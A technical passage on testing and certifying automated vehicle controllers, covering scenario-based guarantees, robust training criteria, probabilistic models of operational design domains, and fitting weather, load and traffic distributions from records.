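When W is a continuous range, drawing values of w at random as well and keeping the worst result works badly. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of ten parameters lies in the worst tenth of its range. A uniform draw lands there with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once takes about 30 billion draws, or nearly a year of computing at a thousand runs per second. A scenario guarantee from a few thousand draws without a failure would still be correct, because V_P is tiny, but it would offer no protection against an opponent who controls all ten parameters or a storm that pushes them into their worst tenths together.

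The worst result among the samples cannot exceed the true worst case, and in high dimensions it can fall well short. Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, measured the shortfall on a small problem with a known answer. At the best decision, the worst case occurs where every uncertain parameter equals zero. They drew the parameters uniformly between −1 and 1. With 20 parameters and a million draws, the average error was 0.25, on an objective that ranges only from −1 to 0.25. Even the draw closest to the worst case typically has some parameter about 0.5 away from zero. With 50 parameters, the error was around 0.5.

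Faes, Sofi and Valdebenito (2025) say in *Avoiding two common pitfalls in uncertainty propagation* that structural engineers often make this mistake. They object that a uniform distribution adds information the interval doesn't contain, and they show that sampling from it is an inefficient way to find the extremes. In one example, a two-bar truss has an uncertain load, material stiffness and cross-section. The truss moves more under a larger load and less if it is stiffer or thicker, so two simulations give the exact extremes. Random sampling took about a million simulations to come within 1%, because only about one draw in a million has all three parameters close enough to their worst values. On a standard test function with 20 inputs, an untuned optimizer found the extremes in about 15,000 evaluations, while 100 million random draws still left an error of about 10% on the upper extreme.

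Faes and colleagues treat the optimizer's answer as the true extreme in these comparisons. But an optimizer also returns only values it has found, so it can fall short of the worst case. To get an actual bound, engineers need a property such as the steady rise and fall in the truss, or a method such as interval arithmetic that encloses the answer from outside.

### Using samples to build the worst-case set

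Samples are much better at showing where most of the probability lies than at finding the worst case. Margellos, Goulart and Lygeros (2014), in *On the Road Between Robust Optimization and the Scenario Approach*, therefore use samples only for the first task and optimization for the second. They draw conditions, fit the smallest box that contains all of them, and then look for a design that works for every condition in the box. This design can fail only if a condition falls outside the box, and the scenario theorem bounds the probability of that. The guarantee holds for any design that works throughout the box, whether or not the design problem is convex.

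The number of samples depends on the size of the box's description, which is two numbers for each uncertain parameter n_δ. Their formula is

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(2n_\delta - 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, a box over five parameters requires 3,246 samples, however complicated the controller is. The matching formula for the ordinary scenario approach gives 17,483 samples for a design with 100 decision variables.

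The engineer still has to solve the worst-case problem over the box. If the worst condition is always at a corner, five parameters mean checking 32 corners, and the number doubles with each further parameter. The method is also cautious, because the corners combine extreme values that may not have occurred together in any sample. In the numerical example of Margellos and colleagues, which allowed a violation probability of 20%, the box gave cheaper designs than the scenario approach with one uncertain parameter and many decision variables. With five uncertain parameters, the box designs cost twice as much on average.

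Smaller boxes reduce this problem. Cordiano, Jafarian and De Schutter (2025), in *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization*, divide the set of conditions into K cells and count how many samples fall in each. The design must then work for every condition in enough cells to make up a share 1 − ε + m of the samples, where m is a margin for counting error. The number of samples must satisfy

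$$N \ge \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2m^2}$$

With 20 cells, β = 10⁻⁴ and a margin of five percentage points, the method requires 4,615 samples. But the margin can't exceed ε. For ε = 1% and a margin of half a point, the number rises to 461,466, so the method suits moderate risks better than very small ones. It also helps an analyst who distrusts uniform draws, because taking the worst case inside each cell removes the need for a distribution there. The analyst then has to measure only the weights of the cells.

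*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) comes closest to the joint guarantee. It samples whole environments and takes a worst case inside each. In one example, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the day's weather determines how likely it is to drift off course. The drift probabilities are unknown, so for each sampled day the method estimates them from up to a million simulated flights and puts an interval around each estimate. It then calculates how a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) performs under the worst probabilities in the intervals. An earlier paper, *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also computes a policy that is robust to every sampled environment, but assumes those environments are fully known.

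Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 sampled days for training and another 300 for verification. With 99% confidence, the drone's chance of completing its task falls below 71.0% on at most 2.7% of days; the observed share was 0.3%. If the performance on each verification day had been known exactly, the bound with no failures among the 300 days would have been 1.5%. The other 1.2 points come from having to estimate the drift probabilities. The method also lets the user discard the worst sampled days to get a higher performance guarantee. Discarding ten raises the bound on the share of days below the guarantee to 7.5%, compared with an observed 5.7%.

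The 2.7% is a share of days, not the drone's failure rate. Even on a day that meets the guarantee, up to 29% of flights may fail.

### Rules for weighing conditions in training

A learned policy is usually better in some conditions and worse in others, so training needs a rule for weighing conditions against each other. Four common rules can lead to four different policies. The entries in this made-up example are scores, and higher is better. "Worst tenth" is the average score over the worst 10% of conditions. Regret is how far a policy's score in a condition falls below the best score any of the four policies achieves there.

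| Policy | Dry (90%) | Wet (9%) | Icy (1%) | Average | Worst tenth | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | **93.6** | 36 | 0 | 30 |
| Rain-cautious | 80 | 70 | 5 | 78.4 | **63.5** | 5 | 20 |
| Moderate | 90 | 60 | 10 | 86.5 | 55 | 10 | **10** |
| Crawling | 30 | 30 | 20 | 29.9 | 29 | **20** | 70 |

The average is the right rule if the weights match how often each condition occurs and good runs can make up for bad ones. It picks the fast policy, which scores zero on ice, because ice has only 1% of the weight.

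Averaging over the worst tenth gives the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) describe it in *EPOpt* as a softer version of worst-case planning. In each round, their algorithm draws a batch of simulated models, runs the policy once in each, and updates it using only the runs with the lowest returns. Learning was unstable when they kept only a small share of the runs from the start, so they used all runs for the first few rounds.

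In tests of EPOpt on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on the worst tenth of runs, with masses drawn from a bell curve, succeeded at nearly every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of CVaR from the benefit of training on many masses. The algorithm also ranks single runs, so an unlucky run in an easy condition can displace a run in a hard condition from the worst tenth.

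CVaR still depends on the sampling distribution. If 1% of roads are icy, a batch of 100 runs contains no ice about 37% of the time, and CVaR computed from such a batch doesn't account for ice. With weights of 40% dry, 30% wet and 30% icy, the moderate policy in the table would score best on average, and the crawling policy would score best on the worst tenth. The minimum and the largest regret don't depend on the weights, so the policies selected by those criteria would stay the same.

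Maximin picks the policy with the best minimum score. It suits conditions chosen by an opponent, and it doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. Adversarial training approximates it with a second learner that chooses the conditions or disturbances and earns a reward when the policy does badly. The second learner may miss the worst condition, so this training alone doesn't give a worst-case bound. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that finding the true optimum is NP-hard for policies without memory, even with two fully known environments. Maximin can also pick a policy that scores much lower in all the other conditions, as the crawling policy shows. And if the set includes a road so slippery that every policy scores zero, all four policies have a minimum of zero and maximin can't choose between them.

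Minimax regret avoids that last problem. On a hopeless road the best achievable score is also zero, so no policy has any regret there. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a training method called PAIRED. One learner designs environments and two others try to solve them. The designer's reward is the gap between the two solvers' scores, so it does well by creating environments that one solver can handle and the other can't yet.

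The gap only estimates regret. If the stronger solver also fails on a road that a better policy could handle, the designer gets no reward for presenting that road, and the weakness can remain after training. A policy with small regret can also be unsafe. The moderate policy is never more than 10 points below the best, yet it scores only 10 on ice. Maximin or a limit on the violation probability is a better fit for a safety requirement that the controller must meet in absolute terms. Whichever rule was used in training, a guarantee still requires testing the finished policy on newly sampled conditions or analyzing its worst case.

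### The charge of conservatism

Critics of worst-case design say it sacrifices too much performance for events that almost never happen. The doubled cost of the five-parameter boxes supports them. Lagoa and Barmish's polynomial example also supports them, because accepting a small risk of instability there allowed considerably larger deviations.

Sampling can also be very conservative. In the simulations of Cordiano and colleagues, the specification allowed violations in 15% of cases. Designs that had to satisfy 2,000 or more sampled constraints violated it in less than 0.1%, and the partition method came closer to the permitted 15%. Some of the conservatism attributed to worst-case bounds comes from assuming that all parameters can be extreme at once. A set that excludes physically impossible combinations, such as ice at 25°C, is less conservative than a box that includes them.

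Whether the performance gained by sampling is real depends on the evidence for the distribution. Where depot records show how cargo sits in the van, the gain is real, and designing for the worst imaginable load would give it up. If nobody knows the frequencies, a lower failure probability may only reflect the weights the analyst chose. In that case, the operator can often enforce a limit that makes the worst case milder. If the van doesn't cross an exposed bridge when the wind exceeds 80 km/h, the engineers need to design for crosswinds only up to that speed, and they can support the limit with a wind gauge and a rule for dispatchers.

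## Turning an operational design domain into a probability distribution

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle consists largely of limits on the conditions the vehicle can meet. For example, a rule might keep a van off exposed bridges when the wind exceeds 80 km/h, but it does not specify how often the wind blows at 30 or 60 km/h. Engineers who want to draw test conditions from the ODD have to add these frequencies themselves.

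### What an ODD description contains

ISO (2023), the international standards body, sets out a hierarchy of attributes for describing ODDs in its standard ISO 34503. The hierarchy has three main branches:

- **Scenery** is everything that stays in place, including road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges belong here too.
- **Environmental conditions** include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and the availability of data connections.
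- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

PAS 1883, a British taxonomy from 2020, makes the same division. An ODD written this way includes some attribute values, excludes others, and allows some only under certain conditions, such as heavy rain only at low speed.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance give a typical list of operating conditions for a car that parks itself. The list defines moderate rain as 0.25 to 0.77 centimetres per hour and the densest of five fog classes as visibility below 60 metres, but it doesn't include how often each condition occurs. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the ODD as a filter that keeps only the relevant traffic situations for testing. A filter can remove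 snowstorms, but it can't determine whether rain should appear in 5% or 50% of the remaining tests.

### The design domain and the target domain

The same ODD can apply in Bergen and in Seville, although rain is far more common in Bergen. The frequencies of operating conditions therefore have to come from the target operational domain, which the British standards body BSI (2023) defines as the real-world conditions a system may experience during deployment. ISO treats the ODD as a specification of the system and the target domain as a description of the environment. Either can cover more conditions than the other. If the target domain covers more, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as stopping safely, for conditions outside its ODD.

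A guarantee meant as a forecast should be about the target domain, because that is where the accidents would happen. Tests drawn only from inside the ODD cover part of it. If Q is the distribution of conditions in deployment, the overall violation probability is

$$V_Q = Q(\text{inside})\,V_{\text{inside}} + Q(\text{outside})\,V_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose the ODD excludes icy roads, 1% of the conditions in the delivery area are icy, and tests bound the violation probability inside the ODD at 0.1%. If the fallback fails in 20% of icy conditions, the overall bound is 0.299%, and two-thirds of it comes from icy conditions, which the tests didn't cover. If the ODD is instead broader than the deployment conditions, many tests would cover conditions the vehicle will rarely meet, such as snow when a vehicle designed for it is deployed in Seville.

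### From limits to cells

In 1993, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the operational profile, which addresses a similar problem in software testing. It lists the operations that users carry out, with the probability of each. Testers draw their tests in the same proportions, so the failure rate in testing forecasts the failure rate in use. Musa built the profile by breaking use down in stages, first by customer and user group, then by system mode, function and single operation. An engineer can count a telephone exchange's operations in its logs, but driving conditions are harder to count because many attributes vary at the same time.

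The construction for a vehicle goes like this:

1. Choose the attributes that can change the outcome of a run. An attribute that the analyst leaves out, such as tyre wear, stays at the simulator's default in every test.
2. Cut each attribute into classes, for instance no, light, moderate and heavy rain. One class from each attribute together make a cell.
3. Exclude the impossible cells, such as snow at 25°C.
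4. Give each attribute its marginal frequencies, which are the shares of its classes regardless of the other attributes.
5. Model how the attributes depend on each other.
6. Draw a cell according to the resulting probabilities.
7. Draw concrete values inside the cell, such as 0.4 centimetres of rain per hour, so that the simulator can run.

The marginal frequencies usually come from recorded data, but they depend on whether one draw represents, say, a kilometre or an hour of driving. If a van covers 10% of its kilometres in heavy traffic at 15 km/h and the rest at 60 km/h, it spends 31% of its driving time in heavy traffic. The frequency of heavy traffic should therefore be 10% for a violation probability per kilometre and 31% for one per hour.

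In principle, a table with one probability per cell would cover steps 3 to 5. With 20 attributes of four classes each, the table has 4²⁰ cells, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At one recorded condition per second, collecting as many observations as there are cells would take nearly 35,000 years.

A Bayesian network makes this manageable. It arranges the attributes so that each depends directly on only a few earlier ones, its parents, and multiplies the conditional probabilities:

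$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{20}) = \prod_{i=1}^{20} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

If no attribute has more than two parents, the network needs at most 879 numbers. An attribute with two parents needs 48, because each of the 16 combinations of its parents' classes requires three free probabilities. If all the attributes were independent, 60 numbers would be enough. The saving is justified only if the omitted links are unimportant, and the analyst decides which links to omit.

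### What independence does to a joint condition

Suppose 30% of a van's driving is in the dark, 10% in rain and 20% in heavy traffic. Multiplying these shares gives 0.6% for all three at once. The next table compares that figure with two made-up vans that have the same three shares. One drives around the clock, so its driving in the dark is mostly on empty roads. The other drives commuter routes and is in the dark mostly during winter rush hours.

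| | Independent | Around the clock | Commuter routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving in the dark | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rain, when it is dark | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Heavy traffic, when it is dark and raining | 20% | 4% | 50% |
| Dark, rain and heavy traffic together | 0.6% | 0.12% | 3% |
| Expected number in 299 draws | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9 |

If the vehicle fails in 10% of these joint conditions and nowhere else, its violation probability is 0.06% under independence, 0.012% for around-the-clock operation and 0.3% on commuter routes. If the requirement were 0.1%, we would wrongly approve the commuter van by assuming independence. The marginal frequencies are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 10%, so measuring them more accurately wouldn't fix the problem.

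Excluding impossible combinations can also distort the frequencies. Suppose it snows 5% of the time, it is cold 20% of the time, and snow falls only when it is cold. If a program draws snow and temperature independently, 4% of its draws combine snow with warm weather. If it discards those, snow makes up only 1.0% of the remaining draws, although the analyst entered 5%.

This matters in languages for describing traffic scenarios, such as Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes. The user places cars and other objects relative to each other, gives distributions for whatever should vary, and adds requirements that every scene must satisfy. The software draws scenes and rejects those that break a requirement, which changes the frequencies as in the snow example. The user can avoid this by listing the possible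 pairs of snow and temperature with their joint probabilities. Scenic makes it easy to write a distribution and sample from it, but the user still has to supply the probabilities. A plain range means a uniform distribution.

### Probabilistically extended ontologies

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, starts from a classifier that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. It recognizes 85% of the dogs and 95% of the cats. Two testers each choose 1,000 photographs:

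| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Tester 2 | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

If the developer had promised 90% accuracy in Germany, the classifier would pass tester 1's test and fail tester 2's, though neither tester made a mistake in testing. Either could have calculated 90.7% by weighting the results by the German ratio of about 3 dogs to 4 cats.

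For larger domains, Wiesbrock proposes the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the logical relations between them. The ontology divides the ODD into cells, and the extension assigns each cell a probability. Wiesbrock considers ordinary Bayesian networks unmaintainable at this scale, because splitting one class in two means revising every conditional probability table that uses it. In a PEON, the modeller specifies only marginal frequencies and short rules for the dependencies, and software computes the conditional tables.

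The marginals come from weather services, statistical offices or railway institutes. Each season, for example, gets a probability of 25%. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so the modeller can store its parameters and let the software recalculate the frequency of each wind-speed class whenever a class boundary changes. When attributes seem to influence each other in a circle, the modeller looks for a common cause. Sunlight, temperature and wind all depend on the time of day, so adding time of day as an attribute can remove the circle.

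A coupling is a joint distribution that reproduces two given marginals. For attributes with n and m classes, the marginals leave (n−1)(m−1) joint probabilities free, and the dependency rule must determine them. The rule can be logical, such as "no snow when it is warm". In the snow example, a coupling keeps both marginals as the analyst entered them and puts all 5% of snow into cold conditions, so it snows a quarter of the time when it is cold.

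The rule can also be a function. Temperature T tends to rise towards midday and fall afterwards, which a curve F(t) over the time of day t can describe roughly. Among all couplings of the two marginals, the software looks for the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{t,T} \text{dist}\big(T, F(t)\big)\; p(t,T)$$

This is the classical transport problem, which Wiesbrock explains with bakeries that must deliver bread to shops at the lowest total cost. The loaves baked and the loaves sold correspond to the two marginals. Here, the software distributes the probability of each time of day over the temperatures, and a penalty that grows with the distance from the curve replaces the delivery cost.

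The optimal coupling follows the curve too closely to account for warm nights, so the modeller can add noise. The software gives each pair of classes i and j a weight of exp(−κ(i−j)²), where i−j is the distance from the rule and a smaller κ means more noise. It then rescales the rows and columns of the table until the marginals are correct again.

In a simplified case, half of all railway lines are urban and half high-speed, half of all curves are sharp and half gentle, and the rule is that urban lines have sharp curves. Without noise, the combination of an urban line and a sharp curve has a probability of 50%. Noise lowers this to 36.6% at κ = 1 and 26.2% at κ = 0.1, close to the 25% under independence. The marginals and the rule are the same at every noise level, so the result depends heavily on κ. Wiesbrock suggests checking such parameters against data, but without records of line type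 and curve type together, the modeller has to guess.

Leaving out the noise also gives gentle urban curves a probability of zero, so no sampled test will ever contain one. Under Wiesbrock's convention, a condition with probability zero does not occur in the ODD and can be disregarded. A dependency rule meant as a rough tendency could therefore remove real conditions from the tests.

### The railway model and its end-of-test criteria

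Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway for driverless trains. A track belongs to a category, such as urban (10%) or freight (40%), and consists of three to seven sections. Each section has a length class, a curvature class and a direction, with left and right equally likely. Under a linear rule, higher categories tend to have longer and straighter sections. The model also includes weather, signals, stations, woods, and two roads on which cars cross the track. The software turns the model into a Bayesian network, samples an abstract scene from it, fills in concrete numbers and renders the result as a simple simulation.

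Many of the model's probabilities are placeholders. The signals' distances along the track, the places where roads cross it and the behaviour of the cars all have uniform distributions, and the model doesn't account for drivers slowing down before a crossing. The example shows that an engineer can build and maintain such a model, but not that its probabilities match any real railway.

Once a PEON exists, the number of tests follows from ordinary statistics. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure probability, and suppose the engineers expect the true value p to be about half of that. They choose a risk α of rejecting a system that is as good as expected and a risk β of accepting one that fails with probability p₀. The number of tests, n, must then satisfy

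$$\sqrt{n}\,(p_0-p) \;\ge\; z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma(p) + z_{1-\beta}\,\sigma(p_0)$$

where σ(p) = √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result and z is the quantile of the standard normal distribution. For p₀ = 1% and both risks at 5%, this gives 3,129 tests. The zero-failure bound required only 299 tests for the same limit, but a system with a true failure probability of 0.5% would pass all 299 just 22% of the time. Most of the extra tests protect the developer of a good system from an unlucky rejection.

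Wiesbrock's other criterion uses a confidence interval. If 0.5% of the tests fail, estimating the failure probability to within 0.25 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 3,074 tests. The system passes if the observed share of failures is below p₀ minus that margin, which is 0.75%. As with the zero-failure bound, the number of tests is the same even if the distribution is badly wrong.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of about 5% within one cell takes 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. They accept that repeating this for every cell in an ODD would take far too many tests, so they propose stratified sampling instead, in which engineers fix the number of tests for each cell and weight the results by the cells' probabilities.

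### The evidence for the method

The experimental support comes from image recognition. Wiesbrock and Großmann trained a classifier on PETA, a collection of labelled pedestrian photographs, and the developer's accuracy figure for it was about 95.5%. They then chose test photographs from the same collection in several ways. Giving the classes equal weight produced an accuracy clearly different from the developer's figure. Matching the marginal frequencies brought the result much closer, and modelling the dependencies as well brought it closer still. It made little difference whether the marginal frequencies came from the collection itself or from the researchers' estimates.

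This suggests that even rough frequencies are much better than equal weights. But the benchmark figure and the photographs in every test set came from the developer. The experiment shows that a PEON can reproduce the accuracy on a known collection. If that collection had too few pedestrians at night, a PEON fitted to it would underrepresent them too.

Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) also found, in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, that the statistical make-up of the test data strongly affects the measured quality. Wiesbrock also co-authored that paper, so the evidence comes from a single circle of researchers. It also concerns single images, whereas a controller's actions change what happens next. Wiesbrock and Großmann left systems trained by reinforcement learning for later work, and in September 2026 Wiesbrock still listed an in-depth test on a concrete AI system and a comparison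 with conventional methods as the next step.

### Values inside a cell

A PEON assigns probabilities to cells, but the simulator needs exact values. Wiesbrock draws these uniformly within each class. A "fast" vehicle, for example, gets a speed between 50 and 150 km/h, with every speed equally likely. Wiesbrock justifies this with a uniformity hypothesis, which requires the modeller to keep dividing classes until the failure rate is the same throughout each cell. If the failure rate were uniform in this way, any distribution inside the cell would give the same violation probability. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this uniformity systematically and recommends making the model as fine as possible.

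Within a cell, the estimated violation probability still depends on which variable is drawn uniformly. Suppose 20% of vehicles are "fast", meaning between 50 and 150 km/h, and the controller fails whenever the speed exceeds 140 km/h. Drawing speed uniformly gives a violation probability of 2.0%. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and drawing it uniformly gives 2.9%. If traffic counts then put 14% of vehicles between 50 and 100 km/h and 6% between 100 and 150, splitting the class at 100 changes the two figures to 1.2% and 1.4%. The extra measurement corrects the estimate and makes the choice of variable less important. Where the engineers can't split a class any further, they can take the worst case inside it, as in the partition method of Cordiano and colleagues.

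### Combinatorial test selection

Many test engineers don't assign probabilities. In combinatorial, or t-way, testing, they choose a small set of tests in which every combination of classes from any t attributes appears at least once. With 20 attributes of four classes each and t = 2, there are 3,040 pairs of classes to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, so a few dozen tests are usually enough.

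Wiesbrock and Großmann tried 2-way, 3-way and 4-way selection with an object detector on COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. None of the selections reproduced the developer's quality figures, and the selected images resembled the training data less as t increased. This is to be expected, because t-way selection tends to give the classes of an attribute similar shares. If dry, wet and icy roads each made up a third of the tests, the vehicle from the first section would have an expected failure share of 13.4%, compared with a V_P of 0.409%.

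Wiesbrock considers combinatorial results invalid without statistical information about the target environment. This is true if they are used to estimate a failure rate, but t-way tests are meant to find failures caused by particular combinations of conditions. A pair of classes that occurs in 0.01% of conditions has a 74% chance of being absent from 3,000 random draws, while a 2-way set always contains it. If that pair always causes a failure, engineers will find the failure after a few dozen tests. A 2-way set can still miss a failure that needs three particular classes together or that occurs in only part of the cell. ISO requires a comparison between the test scenarios and the ODD to analyse coverage, and t-way selection suits that requirement well.

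Wiesbrock proposes reusing such tests by assigning each to its cell and weighting the results by the cells' probabilities. This works for photographs of dogs and cats because there are many of each. But a few dozen tests would leave nearly all of the 10¹² cells empty. Engineers could then weight the results only by something coarse, such as road type, and would have to assume that the tests within each road type are typical of it. It is safer to run the t-way tests first, fix the problems they reveal, and then draw fresh conditions from P for the bound. The t-way tests can't count towards the 299 passes because they aren't samples from P.

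## Estimating weather, loads and other road users from records

Within a cell of the operational design domain, such as "moderate rain", the simulator needs an exact rainfall value, which Wiesbrock draws uniformly. If rainfall records exist, an analyst can instead fit a density to them and use it alongside the Bayesian network that weights the cells.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), written for assessing pollution risks, separates variability from uncertainty in a distribution fitted to records. Rainfall varies from day to day however long anyone measures it, and the sampling distribution P should describe this variability. Uncertainty about P comes from having too few records or the wrong ones, and better records can reduce it.

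### Weather: from the station to the road

A weather station gives the share of hours in which it rains. A guarantee about driving requires the share of *driving* that takes place in rain. If r_h is the frequency of rain in season h, and w_h is the share of the system's driving in that season, then

$$P(\text{rain while driving}) = \sum_h w_h\, r_h$$

Suppose it rains in 10% of winter hours and 5% of summer hours, or 7.5% over the year. A heating-oil van that does 80% of its driving in winter drives in rain 9% of the time. This calculation assumes that, within a season, rain doesn't affect how much the van drives. Rain probably does affect how much a robotaxi drives. If a rainy hour brings twice as many trips as a dry one, 14% of trips take place in rain, even though it rains in only 7.5% of hours. If the operator suspends service in heavy rain, the share of trips in heavy rain falls to zero.

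To measure these shares, an analyst can match trip logs to weather records by time and place. A new service has no logs, so the analyst might use a taxi company's instead. EPA accepts such surrogate data if the analyst justifies their use, and recommends checking them against local data, even if only a small amount is available.

The averaging period matters too. Six millimetres of rain recorded in an hour may all have fallen in ten minutes, at a rate of 36 millimetres per hour, and a vehicle that brakes during those ten minutes has to cope with the higher rate.

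Weather records also contain less independent data than their size suggests. Ten years of hourly measurements give 87,600 values but cover only ten winters. If a severe winter comes once in 20 years on average, the record has a 60% chance of containing none. Drawing whole recorded days, rather than single values, at least preserves the combinations of rain, wind and temperature that occurred.

### Loads: sites that peak together, and tails beyond the record

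For a delivery van, the depot's weighings give the distribution of payloads directly. Loads at several sites are harder to estimate because they tend to rise together. Suppose a controller manages the electricity supply of two towns, where each town's daily peak demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 10 MW. The controller has to cut off some customers when the total exceeds 240 MW. If the towns' demands were independent, it would have to do so on 0.23% of days. But cold weather increases heating in both towns, and with a correlation of 0.8 between their demands, the figure rises to 1.8%. EPA warns that such dependencies matter most at the high end of a distribution. When there are too few data to measure them, it recommends reporting the result for a range of assumed dependencies.

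Rare overloads raise another problem, because the demand that matters may be higher than any on record. Extreme-value theory provides a standard form for the tail. For many distributions, the amount y by which demand X exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential decay. A positive ξ makes extreme values more likely, and a negative ξ means demand has a maximum.

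Suppose total demand exceeded 230 MW on 100 of 2,000 recorded days, the transformers trip at 290 MW, and the best fit is ξ = 0 with σ = 8 MW. With 100 days above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so its 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.2. The scale σ changes with ξ because the curve still has to fit the same records.

| ξ | σ | How often demand exceeds 290 MW |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.6 MW | Never (the maximum is 278 MW) |
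| 0 | 8 MW | Once in 99 years |
| 0.2 | 6.4 MW | Once in 11 years |

All three curves are compatible with the records. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because days of high demand cluster in cold spells. If the 100 days belong to only 20 separate spells, the standard error is closer to 0.22.

A goodness-of-fit test won't show which curve is right. EPA notes that these tests rarely detect small misfits in small samples, and that in large samples they reject distributions over differences too small to matter. It recommends choosing the widest family of distributions consistent with what the analyst knows, and collecting extra data in the tails. For the transformers, a cautious analyst would run the tests with ξ = 0.2 as well as with the best fit.

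### Manoeuvres fitted to recorded traffic

To sample how another car brakes or cuts in, an analyst needs a short list of numbers that describes the manoeuvre. One approach is to assume a shape in advance, for instance that speed falls along part of a sine wave. de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, derive the list from recorded traffic instead. For a car that brakes ahead of the test vehicle, their method works like this:

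1. **Collect the manoeuvres.** Twenty people drove a car with radars and a camera along a prescribed route, mostly on highways. The 63 hours of data contained 1,150 cases of the car ahead slowing down, and 289 cut-ins.
2. **Describe each one in full.** The description consists of the leading car's acceleration at 50 equally spaced instants, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap, 53 numbers in all.
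3. **Scale and centre the numbers.** The scaling gives the 50 accelerations together the same importance as each of the other three numbers. Subtracting the average manoeuvre leaves only the differences.
4. **Find the main patterns.** Singular value decomposition factors the table of manoeuvres into patterns, ordered by how much of the variation they account for. Each manoeuvre is the average plus a weighted sum of these patterns. The first four account for 90.4% of the variation, so four weights can replace the 53 numbers.
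5. **Estimate the density of the weights.** Kernel density estimation puts a small Gaussian bump on each recorded manoeuvre and averages the bumps. The researchers set the width of the bumps by leaving out one record at a time and checking how well the others predict it.
6. **Draw new manoeuvres.** The computer picks a recorded manoeuvre at random, adds Gaussian noise to its four weights, and converts the result back into a speed profile.

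If v_i holds the weights of manoeuvre i, N is the number of manoeuvres and K_h is a Gaussian bump of width h, the density in step 5 is

$$\hat f(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(v - v_i)$$

It needs no assumption about the overall shape of the distribution, and it preserves dependencies between the weights.

De Gelder and colleagues generated 10,000 braking manoeuvres and scored them by their distance from records held back for testing, with a penalty for being too close to the training records. Their method scored 0.84, where lower is better. Treating the four weights as independent raised the score to 0.99, and assuming a sine-shaped speed profile raised it to between 2.31 and 4.76. For the cut-ins, which were fewer, all the variants that used singular value decomposition scored between 1.28 and 1.33, and treating the weights as independent did slightly better than modelling their dependence.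 A flexible density evidently needs more than a few hundred records to outperform the simpler assumption of independence.

Keeping only four patterns also smooths the acceleration. This preserves the average deceleration but turns short, hard braking into longer, gentler braking, which could make a test too easy. The researchers warn that because every new manoeuvre is a variation on a recorded one, the method is unlikely to generate emergency braking or reckless cut-ins if the data contain none.

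### Recorded drivers were reacting to somebody else

This method fixes the other car's whole trajectory before the test starts. That is reasonable for a car ahead, whose driver seldom reacts to the car behind, but it fails when the other driver would have responded to the vehicle under test.

Suppose a recorded driver merged onto a motorway because the recording car slowed to make room. If the simulator replays this merge beside an automated vehicle that keeps its speed, the two collide, though a real driver would probably have waited. Replay can also hide collisions. A recorded driver who braked for a pushy human will brake at the same moment for the automated vehicle, even if a real driver wouldn't have noticed it in time. Because the errors go in both directions, replay doesn't give a cautious estimate of the failure rate.

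de Gelder and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed trajectory with a model of a driver, and sampling the model's parameters. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, contains models of this kind with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, set each simulated driver's preferred speed from the recorded traffic. Liang drew other traits, including reaction time and how imperfectly people drive, from distributions chosen in advance. The analyst's choice of distribution therefore returns inside the driver model.

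### Learned traffic simulators

A neural network can learn from recorded traffic how road users react. SMART, a simulator built on such a network, predicts each road user's next short movement from the current scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. It then updates the scene and predicts again, so the simulated traffic can react to the vehicle under test.

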